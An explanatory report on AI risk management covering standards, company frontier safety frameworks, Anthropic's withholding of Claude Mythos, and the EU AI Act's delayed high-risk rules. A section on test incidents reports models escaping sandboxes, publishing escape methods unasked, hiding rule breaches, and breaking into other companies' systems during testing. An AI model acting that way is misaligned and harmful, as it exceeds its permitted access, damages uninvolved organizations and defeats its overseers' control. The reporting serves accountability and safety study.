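Suppose the hospital's vendor has a 42001 certificate. An auditor has examined the part of the company named on the certificate and found a working system, with an AI policy, someone responsible for it, and staff who assess risks and follow up on failures. This is of some use to the hospital, which will need the vendor to respond when errors appear. But the hospital cannot tell from the certificate whether the model makes serious errors in 2% of drafts or in 20%. The vendor chose its own criteria for acceptable risk, and these may be too loose even if the process is well run. The certificate also does not establish compliance with the EU AI Act, for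 which European bodies are writing separate harmonized standards.

The survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early AI audits, developers often selected and paid the assessor and defined the scope, and some could veto the publication of bad results. Companies seeking a 42001 certificate also choose and pay their auditor, though accreditation bodies supervise many of the certifiers.

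### Whose losses count

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. Product-safety standards use a narrower definition, which ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, gives as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the narrower definition for frontier AI because the main aim there is to protect people.

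The difference can change a decision. Suppose that six months after launch, the hospital's model is harming 3 patients a year, one more than unaided doctors would. Each injury costs the patient $600,000 in care, lost earnings and suffering, and one injured patient in five wins full compensation. The extra injury then costs the hospital an expected $120,000 a year, while the model saves it $500,000. If the hospital's objectives are financial, the uncertainty looks favorable and it should keep the model running. Under the safety definition, there is one more injury a year and the estimate exceeds the tolerance. A third approach is to add up everyone's gains and losses. The hospital gains $380,000 a year and the patients lose $480,000 after compensation, for a combined loss of $100,000.

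ISO 31000 and NIST both count transferring a risk as a way of treating it. If the hospital buys insurance that pays the claims, its own risk falls but the patients' risk does not change. Ziosi and colleagues leave such transfers out of their account of risk mitigation because transferring a risk does not reduce harm.

A hospital can use ISO 31000 without neglecting its patients. Most hospitals count patient safety among their objectives, so the injuries matter under either definition. The problem is that ISO 31000 lets each organization choose its objectives, and a company whose product mostly endangers strangers has less reason than a hospital to include those people's safety.

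NIST's framework falls somewhere in between. It borrows from ISO 31000 the idea that effects can be good or bad, but it considers harm to everything from individuals to the planet. Yet it defines risk tolerance as an organization's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. In the example, the hospital sets the tolerance, although patients bear most of the risk.

### Does adoption reduce harm?

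There seems to be no published evidence that organizations cause less harm after adopting the NIST framework or the ISO documents. In 2023 NIST promised to work on evaluating its framework, including how to measure "bottom-line improvements" in the trustworthiness of AI systems. Most of the benefits NIST expected were procedural, such as clearer documentation and better information sharing. It acknowledged that using the framework would not by itself give organizations the right incentives.

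A simple comparison of adopters and non-adopters would not show whether the framework works. Careful organizations probably adopt first, which would make the framework look better than it is. Adopters also look harder for incidents and so record more of them, which would make it look worse. A chain of hospitals could test it better by introducing the framework at its sites in random order and having outsiders count the errors in signed summaries. Such a study would be feasible, at least for ordinary uses of AI.

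Evidence on some of the practices these documents recommend is discouraging. Ziosi and colleagues cite research in which only a small fraction of reported AI incidents led to any visible response. They also cite a study of the documentation developers publish with their models, in which the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those most often left empty. These findings are a reason not to treat paperwork as a sign of safety, but they don't show that the standards are useless, since many of those developers may never have tried to follow them.

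### Where the methods fail for frontier models

The hospital knows what the model is for, has thousands of old records to test it on, and has doctors who can recognize a wrong dose. Ziosi and colleagues go through the risk management cycle stage by stage and find that frontier developers often lack equivalents of these advantages.

The first problem is a lack of historical data. Standard methods use past incidents to estimate what might go wrong and how often. Several public databases collect AI incidents, but many rely on voluntary reports, so they reflect what attracts attention more than what is likely or severe. They also contain nothing about disasters that have not happened yet. There is just as little data on safeguards, because many are new. A developer can therefore be unsure how large a risk was originally and how much a safeguard reduced it.

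Other industries have partly solved this problem by breaking systems into parts. For American airliners, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can observe such a rate directly in a new aircraft, so engineers estimate it from the failure rates of components and the ways those failures can combine. A language model has no comparable components with known failure rates, and its harms depend heavily on what users do with it.

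The aviation figure is also an acceptance criterion, a limit used to decide whether a risk is tolerable. Frontier AI has few of these. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier developers instead mostly use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability is only a stand-in for risk. The same skill at finding software flaws is more dangerous when many criminals have access to it and few defenders have fixed their systems. Some harms, such as discrimination, may not show up in a capability test.

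Reducing the risk is harder too. Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard from the design, then to add guards, and to use warnings only as a last resort. For a language model, the closest equivalent to removing the hazard is filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that this can work for specialized scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Methods that try to remove knowledge after training usually only suppress it, and determined users can bring it back. So developers depend heavily on guards, which let some attacks through. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

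Some of these problems may become less serious. Researchers have begun to build risk models that break an attack into steps and estimate how much AI helps with each, and one group has applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. These models still rely on expert judgment where data are missing, but they produce estimates of harm that a regulator could compare with a threshold.

Risk can also build up across the industry, even if individual companies estimate their own risks better. Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to some baseline, and the baseline may be a competitor's model. Suppose six companies each release two models a year, and each accepts a model that is 5% riskier than the riskiest one already available. After a year, the newest model is about 80% riskier than the one that started the sequence. After three years, it is nearly six times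 as risky. Every company has stayed within its own limit, and no problem would appear in any of their risk registers.

Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. A fixed baseline would expose the drift, but only if the companies all used the same one, and they currently don't. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, so an airline cannot justify a more dangerous aircraft by pointing to a rival's.

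## Company safety frameworks and the decision to hold back Claude Mythos

The companies that build frontier models have mostly written their own safety limits, in policies called frontier safety frameworks. These link what a model can do to tests, safeguards and release decisions. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since built on them.

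### From a threshold to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, hard to reverse and measurable in advance. Persuasion did not meet these criteria, so OpenAI now handles political manipulation under other policies.

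There are two thresholds for biological weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without a human.

Testers start with automated tests. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because a determined criminal may find a way around the refusals. A score above a preset level suggests that the model has reached a threshold, and OpenAI may then order slower studies, such as laboratory work or attacks by outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

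If it has, staff write a second report that lists the ways somebody could cause severe harm with the model, matches each one to a safeguard, and assesses the remaining risk. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified what "adequate" means at the Critical level. The advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

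The developer therefore has to show that the model is safe enough, as defenders of precaution want. But it has to convince only itself.

### The current versions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) have the same basic parts but different thresholds and different people in charge.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
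| Version | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | 2, April 15, 2025 | 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
| Dangers covered | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and loss of control |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The "appropriate governance function" |

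OpenAI's version is the oldest and may soon be replaced. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that a new one was coming. In May the company had added a separate governance document covering its legal duties, but OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 17, 2024. The latest adds lower thresholds for harms that are significant but not severe. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the company widely releases a model that has reached one of the main thresholds. But the governance section is a single paragraph and names no officer. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement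 but this section as thin.

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 19, 2023, five of them in 2026. The biggest change came with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions listed the safeguards each level of capability required, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following "unilaterally". In exchange, it publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models and on whether the benefits justify that risk. Outsiders must review a report only if it both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's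 board, asks for a review.

The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons used to be whether a model could "significantly help" a team of experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the April safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, conceded that on a very literal reading this model and many others already could, but argued that this reading missed the danger the company had in mind. On May 26 Anthropic adopted a narrower test: whether the model can substitute for one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could develop such a weapon. The new definition is clearer and may well be better, but outsiders can't hold a company to a threshold that it rewrites after its own model has arguably crossed it.

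### What the companies promise if rivals are less careful

All three frameworks account for the possibility that competitors will have weaker safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection, but it must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

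Google DeepMind's version is looser. When the company judges whether a residual risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers guard them. If a similar model with few safeguards is already available, releasing Google DeepMind's model probably adds little danger. The clause does not require an announcement or a margin over the rival.

Anthropic, by contrast, promises to delay a model advanced enough to automate AI research in only two situations. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will hold the model back until it has a strong safety argument. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. In other situations it would "strongly consider" a pause but doesn't guarantee one. If industry-wide risk is high and comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead,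 the board and the trust must approve the decision.

The reasoning is sound for any single release, because one company's safeguards do little if a rival offers a similar model without them. But applying it repeatedly produces the "boiling frog" drift in standards that Ziosi and colleagues describe. OpenAI's rule at least keeps its standards from falling below those of its least careful rival, but those could be very low.

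### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the most detailed assessment so far. They scored all twelve companies on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a percentage, quoted the relevant text, explained the score and suggested an improvement. They then weighted the criteria to produce totals.

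Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | What the researchers looked for | Median | Best existing practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | A search for known and unknown dangers, and models of how they cause harm | 16% | 47% |
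| Analyzing and evaluating risks | A stated risk tolerance, turned into measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Safeguards specified in advance, and monitoring of whether they work | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Clear decision-makers, independent checks and public reporting | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow those practices from other industries, though few have done so. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

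Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers outside their predefined categories. All scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining a measurable condition. They mostly addressed loss of control over AI by describing research they hoped to do. Many also wrote that they "may consider" a pause, a promise they would keep whether or not they paused.

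The exact percentages deserve some caution. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, also led the earlier paper that supplied the benchmark, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A careful company with a vague document would score lower than a careless one with a good document. The scores also predate the 2026 versions from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the finding about vague promises does not depend on the weights, and readers often cannot tell from a framework what a company will do with a dangerous model.

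### What the tests of Claude Mythos Preview found

Anthropic faced such a model a few months later. Early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview had very strong general abilities, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of the model's behavior before allowing wide internal use on February 24, 2026.

The standard hacking tests soon became too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that the model solved all 35 challenges in one common set on each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. An outside group tested an early version on a simulated corporate network that would take an expert over ten hours to break into. Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete the simulation.

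The most persuasive evidence came from real software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, which is known for its security. These results are hard to dismiss as an artifact of the test, because the developers could check the flaws and fix them.

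The simulated networks in these tests had no active defenders. The model failed to complete a simulation of industrial equipment, and it could not find a new way out of a properly configured and fully updated test environment. In a test on the Firefox browser, from which testers had removed some of the usual protections, almost every success relied on the same two flaws. The tests therefore show that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself, but they are less informative about well-defended ones. However, its performance was still improving when it reached the testers' computing limit, so the results probably understate what it could do.

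### The decision and the alternatives

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos generally available and would instead give access to selected defenders under a program called Project Glasswing. The program included eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Its terms restricted participants to cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

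Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the company to hold back Claude Mythos. The policy has no threshold for hacking, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had thresholds for it. Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the policy, and it concluded that catastrophic risk remained low for the dangers the policy does cover. The most prominent case of a developer holding back a model therefore happened outside its framework. This supports SaferAI's criticism of predefined categories, though it also shows that managers can act on a danger their policy omits.

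Where the policy did apply, Anthropic's compliance is in dispute. The policy requires a discussion of the risks when the company publicly deploys a much more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, an online critique, argues that the company missed this deadline. Some partners had used the model for several weeks before Anthropic published its analysis on April 7. The analysis would be late if access for a few partners counts as public deployment, and the safety report can be read either way on that point. It applies the policy's rule for released models, but also says that the model "has not been released".

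Anthropic could have released Claude Mythos in the ordinary way, which would have helped every defender, including small hospitals and volunteer programmers who were not invited to join Glasswing. But it would have helped attackers just as quickly, and an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw.

Anthropic could also have released the model with filters that block dangerous requests, but searching for a flaw looks much the same whether the person plans to fix it or exploit it. Anthropic's monitoring sorts requests by how often they are innocent. For general releases, the company planned to block requests that are rarely innocent and most of those that are ambiguous and potentially harmful. In April, it wanted to try such safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

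Keeping the model entirely inside the company would have given outsiders the least chance to misuse it, but partners could not have used it to search their own software while other developers worked on similar models. Limited access was a compromise, similar to the bounded trials that suit uncertain cases in Kaivanto's decision model. The main drawback of limited access is that a private company chose who received a powerful defensive tool first.

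According to the May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations.

Later that month Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners. The US government soon forced the company to withdraw both for a few weeks. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to the company's most capable models.

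General users therefore waited about two months for a model of this class and received it without the dangerous functions. If the safeguards work, the delay and the missing functions are a small sacrifice.

### Can one company's restraint work?

Critics of such restraint argue that it achieves nothing if someone else builds the same model. Anthropic largely accepts the premise. When it announced Glasswing, it predicted that similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. It also says in its policy that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Google DeepMind likewise thinks that some of its security measures have limited value unless the entire field adopts them.

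The prediction about speed has proved correct. During the summer OpenAI reported that it could not rule out a Critical rating for hacking in its unreleased model Astra. On September 1 it confirmed the rating, its first at that level. Two days later, just under five months after the Glasswing announcement, it released the model widely as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the release's stronger protections against harmful use.

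Anthropic held back Claude Mythos to give defenders a head start. It was not trying to keep such abilities out of the world, which would have failed. The critics' premise that attackers will soon have similar tools is a reason to hold the model back, because it makes a head start more useful.

Its value depends on how fast people repair software. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders start with 10,000 known flaws and find no more. Fixing 1,500 a month would leave 2,500 open after five months, while fixing 3,000 a month would clear them all within four. The May update suggests that repair was the slow step, so funding for open-source maintainers may have mattered as much as access to the model.

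The argument about rivals is stronger against long delays. A company that held back its best model for two years would probably lose customers, staff and influence without preventing the danger. This supports common rules or agreements between developers, but it does not show that a two-month delay is pointless.

The Astra release also exposed a problem with OpenAI's framework. The 2025 text called for a halt in development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but it did not specify them. OpenAI may have written a good specification before September, but it had to do so with a finished model waiting for release, when a company has the strongest reason to find its own safeguards adequate.

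### When the tests themselves caused harm

The frameworks focus on what happens after release, but between July and September 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had already entered other organizations' systems during tests.

A warning had come in April. In one test of an early version of Mythos Preview, a simulated user asked it to escape from an isolated computer and notify a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic also found rare cases, fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, in which early versions apparently broke a rule knowingly and then tried to hide it. Even at that rate, a million interactions could include nearly ten such cases.

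The best-known incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, during internal hacking tests its models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then some of Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

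Anthropic disclosed four intrusions by Claude models between July 30 and September 9. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued their tasks. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta also confirmed an intrusion, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google did too, according to the Indian Express article *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

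These incidents exposed a conflict in the risk management cycle. To learn how dangerous a model is, testers weaken its safeguards, as OpenAI had done in the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. This improves the measurement but leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main barrier protecting outsiders, and at several companies that barrier failed. A developer that tests its models more thoroughly, as the frameworks encourage, also runs more tests in which isolation can fail.

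The capability ratings gave little warning. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and it played no part in the Hugging Face incident, so none of the models involved had the company's highest rating. A model that can't cause a catastrophe can still break into a company if its test is set up badly. Limits on customer access, like those in Project Glasswing, would not have prevented the intrusions either, because they began inside the developers' own tests.

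The damage seems to have been far less than the thousands of deaths that OpenAI's framework covers. The developers also learned about a dangerous tendency before it caused more serious harm, but the organizations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to be involved.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company responded by tightening the security of its research environments and monitoring more of its models' written reasoning. According to Constantin, the new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing. A company that accepts this while its rivals do not is at a disadvantage, so the problem of unilateral restraint applies to testing as well as release. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage from research to public release, along with procedures for disclosing incidents. The company also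 wants governments to require all frontier developers to secure the systems they control, and to give public institutions the means to test models before release.

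## The EU's rules for high-risk uses and why they were postponed

Company safety frameworks deal with a few catastrophic dangers from the most capable models. The EU AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, also covers more ordinary harms, such as software unfairly rejecting a job or loan applicant. Its main rules for such systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

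### The tiers and how a system gets into one

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by their use. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four tiers. The same language model can be in the lowest tier when it filters spam and in the second-highest when it sorts job applications. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

| Tier | Examples | What the Act requires | Applies from |
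|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, "nudifier" apps | A ban, with narrow exceptions for some police uses | February 2025 (nudifiers: December 2, 2026) |
| High-risk: listed uses | CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring | Checks before sale and monitoring afterwards | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk: regulated products | AI safety components in medical devices or elevators | The same, as part of the product's own safety assessment | August 2, 2028 |
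| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026, for most duties |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | Nothing new | – |

The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, classifies its own product. Under *Article 6* of the Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess, or a safety component of such a product. Or its purpose may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing and migration.

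A system with a listed purpose can still fall outside the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or tidies up work a person has already finished. Software that converts CVs to a common layout would probably be exempt, but software that ranks the candidates would not. In the European Commission's example of a job agency whose caseworkers rely on such rankings, the exceptions do not apply because the rankings affect which candidates the agency refers to employers. A system that leaves the final decision to a recruiter may still be high-risk if it heavily influences who advances, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

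A provider that claims an exception must write down its reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this registration. Lawmakers kept it but reduced the information required, as *AI Omnibus deal*, a critique by the digital rights network EDRi, points out.

### A recruitment tool and its duties

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and picks out the candidates worth interviewing. All figures in this example are invented.

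Article 9 requires the company to have a risk management system. The company must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must estimate those risks for both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter never looking beyond the software's shortlist. It then chooses safeguards in the usual order for safety engineering, starting with design changes where technically feasible and ending with information or training for customers.

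The company must also test the software before sale, against measures and thresholds set in advance. The company decides that women must reach the shortlist at least 90% as often as men with comparable qualifications. In a test on 1,000 applications from each group, the software shortlists 300 men and 240 women, or 80% as many. The engineers discover that it penalizes gaps in employment, including parental leave. After they remove this factor, the software shortlists 285 women, or 95% as many, and passes.

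If 200,000 such women apply through the software each year, they would lose 12,000 shortlist places under the original version and 3,000 under the new one. Article 9 requires this residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable". But with samples of this size, the true gap could still be as large as 55 women per thousand, close to the original 60. The Act does not set a sample size, an acceptable gap or a margin of error.

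**Data and documentation.** The training data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. To find out whether the software also disadvantages ethnic minorities, the company needs to know some applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The Act lets the company use such data for this purpose if no other data will do, but requires it to delete them afterwards. The company must also compile a technical file on the system and warn employers about foreseeable misuse in its instructions.

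**Human oversight.** A person must be able to supervise the system, to a degree that matches its risks and autonomy. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026, European Journal of Risk Regulation) suggests that periodic audits and an option to override the software might be enough for a system that screens CVs. The audits seem more important, because a recruiter who reads only the 50 shortlisted applications out of 2,000 will catch a bad candidate on the shortlist but never see a good one the software ranked 1,500th.

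Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the requirements. For some biometric systems and many products, this can involve a notified body, an outside organization that a government has authorized to carry out assessments. For recruitment tools and the other listed uses outside biometrics, Article 43 prescribes internal control, which involves no outside body. The company checks its own quality management system, technical file and development process, then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. The Commission can later require outside assessment for these uses if self-assessment proves ineffective and enough notified bodies exist.

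**Fundamental rights impact assessment.** Some deployers, the organizations that use a system, must do their own assessment before first use. *Article 27* requires them to describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will supervise it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the national authority but do not need its approval. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance scoring systems. A city council that buys the recruitment software must do the assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses it to reject ten times as many applicants generally need not. Countries may be able to close part of this gap for the public sector, since *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the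 article sets a minimum that national authorities can exceed.

No official therefore examines the recruitment software before it goes on sale. Authorities can investigate it later and take it off the market, but until then only the provider assesses it, as under a frontier safety framework. Here, though, the law requires the provider to do the assessment and keep a file that an inspector can demand.

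### Is the Act precautionary?

The bans are the most precautionary part of the Act. Teichmann considers them in effect an application of the precautionary principle, because they forbid whole practices before harm occurs. He compares the high-risk tier to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a safety engineering rule that requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

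This is a sensible way to run the recruitment company, but it doesn't quite match the text of Article 9. Suppose the engineers could recover 2,000 of the 3,000 lost places by building a separate model for each occupation, for €10 million a year, or €5,000 a place. Under ALARP, the company could argue that this cost is grossly disproportionate. But Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks by design "as far as technically feasible" and does not mention cost. Teichmann reads other phrases as allowing providers to consider cost, such as the "appropriate balance" they must strike between measures. Courts may well agree with him, since EU law generally requires proportionality, but providers can't yet be sure.

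The standard also becomes stricter over time. Providers must take account of the state of the art, so a bias that nobody can remove today may be acceptable now but not in three years, if better methods exist by then. Teichmann sees this as a way to keep a fixed law up to date. It helps with harms that engineers learn to reduce, but it cannot determine how much discrimination is tolerable until then, and much of that judgment currently falls to the company selling the software. Teichmann acknowledges that the Act has no numerical thresholds for such harms and that setting them takes political and ethical judgment.

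Article 9 may also have a gap where precaution would matter most. In Teichmann's view, a provider that cannot reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level should not deploy the system. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If most employers in a city buy the same recruitment software, a candidate it misjudges may struggle to find work there. No change to the software fully removes that risk, so on a literal reading the provider could leave it out of the assessment. A regulator could reply that the overall residual risk must still be acceptable, but the text does not clearly support either reading.

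The high-risk tier resembles the weak form of the precautionary principle, although it requires the developer to supply the evidence. The strong form would require much more than a company's own finding that 3,000 lost places are acceptable.

### How the rules came to be postponed

Because the requirements are general, the Act relies on harmonized standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume it meets the corresponding requirement unless evidence shows otherwise. Teichmann expects most companies to take this route once they can. For the recruitment company, a standard could specify how to test whether the training data represent real applicants, or how to measure a gap between men and women.

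In May 2023, the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The first harmonized standard appeared only in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. That standard covers quality management, so it helps the recruitment company organize its work but probably won't specify how large a gap is acceptable.

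Many governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules and approve notified bodies. Companies complained about the cost of preparing without either. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that included the delay. Euronews (2025) quoted an industry group that wanted further changes, including a higher computing threshold for models with systemic risk. The consumer organization BEUC called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech".

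Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had to agree before August 2, 2026, or the original rules would apply. Mondaq reports that negotiators failed to reach an expected deal in late April because they disagreed about products already covered by other safety laws. They reached one on May 7. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* explains that the new fixed dates were meant to allow time for the standards and other support to be ready. Parliament approved the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29, according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal site. The changes postponed the rules by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products.

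The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final law, acknowledges in its preamble that missing standards and authorities had made compliance "heavier than expected" and that keeping the old date risked a significant increase in costs. The law also made changes that had little to do with timing. It moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and obliges the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. EDRi objects that machinery law deals with physical safety, while AI in a factory can also set the pace of work and monitor workers.

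The main addition was the ban on nudifiers, which the Commission had not proposed. Since December 2, 2026, nobody may sell or use an AI system to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and its developer has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. A developer with good filters may keep selling its generator even if a determined user occasionally gets past them, but it must respond when it learns of such cases. Legislators added the ban because the apps were already widespread and harming people, and an innovation-led system is supposed to regulate in response to harm of this kind.

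### Sensible sequencing or a failed design?

Defenders of the postponement can argue that it changed little besides the order of events. The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, emphasized that the original proposal left the risk tiers and the main duties intact. Enforcing the duties in August 2026 would have meant inspecting companies against unfinished criteria. In Kaivanto's terms, inspectors would have had a low d′, meaning little ability to tell good providers from bad, and would have imposed costs on both, which large companies with many lawyers would have handled best.

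Alison Harcourt, Claudio Radaelli and Philipp Trein see a more basic problem with the Act, which they call a "rigidity trap" in a study described in the University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*. The EU tried to anticipate the risks of AI and, after years of negotiation, wrote comprehensive rules, or "guardrails". The researchers argue that such rules take so much political effort that lawmakers find it easier to repeal parts of them than to adjust them to new evidence. They prefer the American approach, which they compare to leashes. States pass narrower laws once a specific danger, such as deepfakes in elections, is clear, and other states can copy the laws that work.

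The Omnibus offers some support for this view. Changing a date required a full legislative procedure that took eight months, and a dispute over product rules delayed a deal even though everyone knew the deadline was approaching. But legislators also wrote a detailed new ban in those eight months, which suggests that the EU can add rules as well as remove them. The high-risk duties have never applied, so it is too early to say that they don't work. A leash also has the usual drawback of ex post rules. A woman whom the recruitment software rejects will rarely know why, so the harm may never become clear enough for a legislature to respond.

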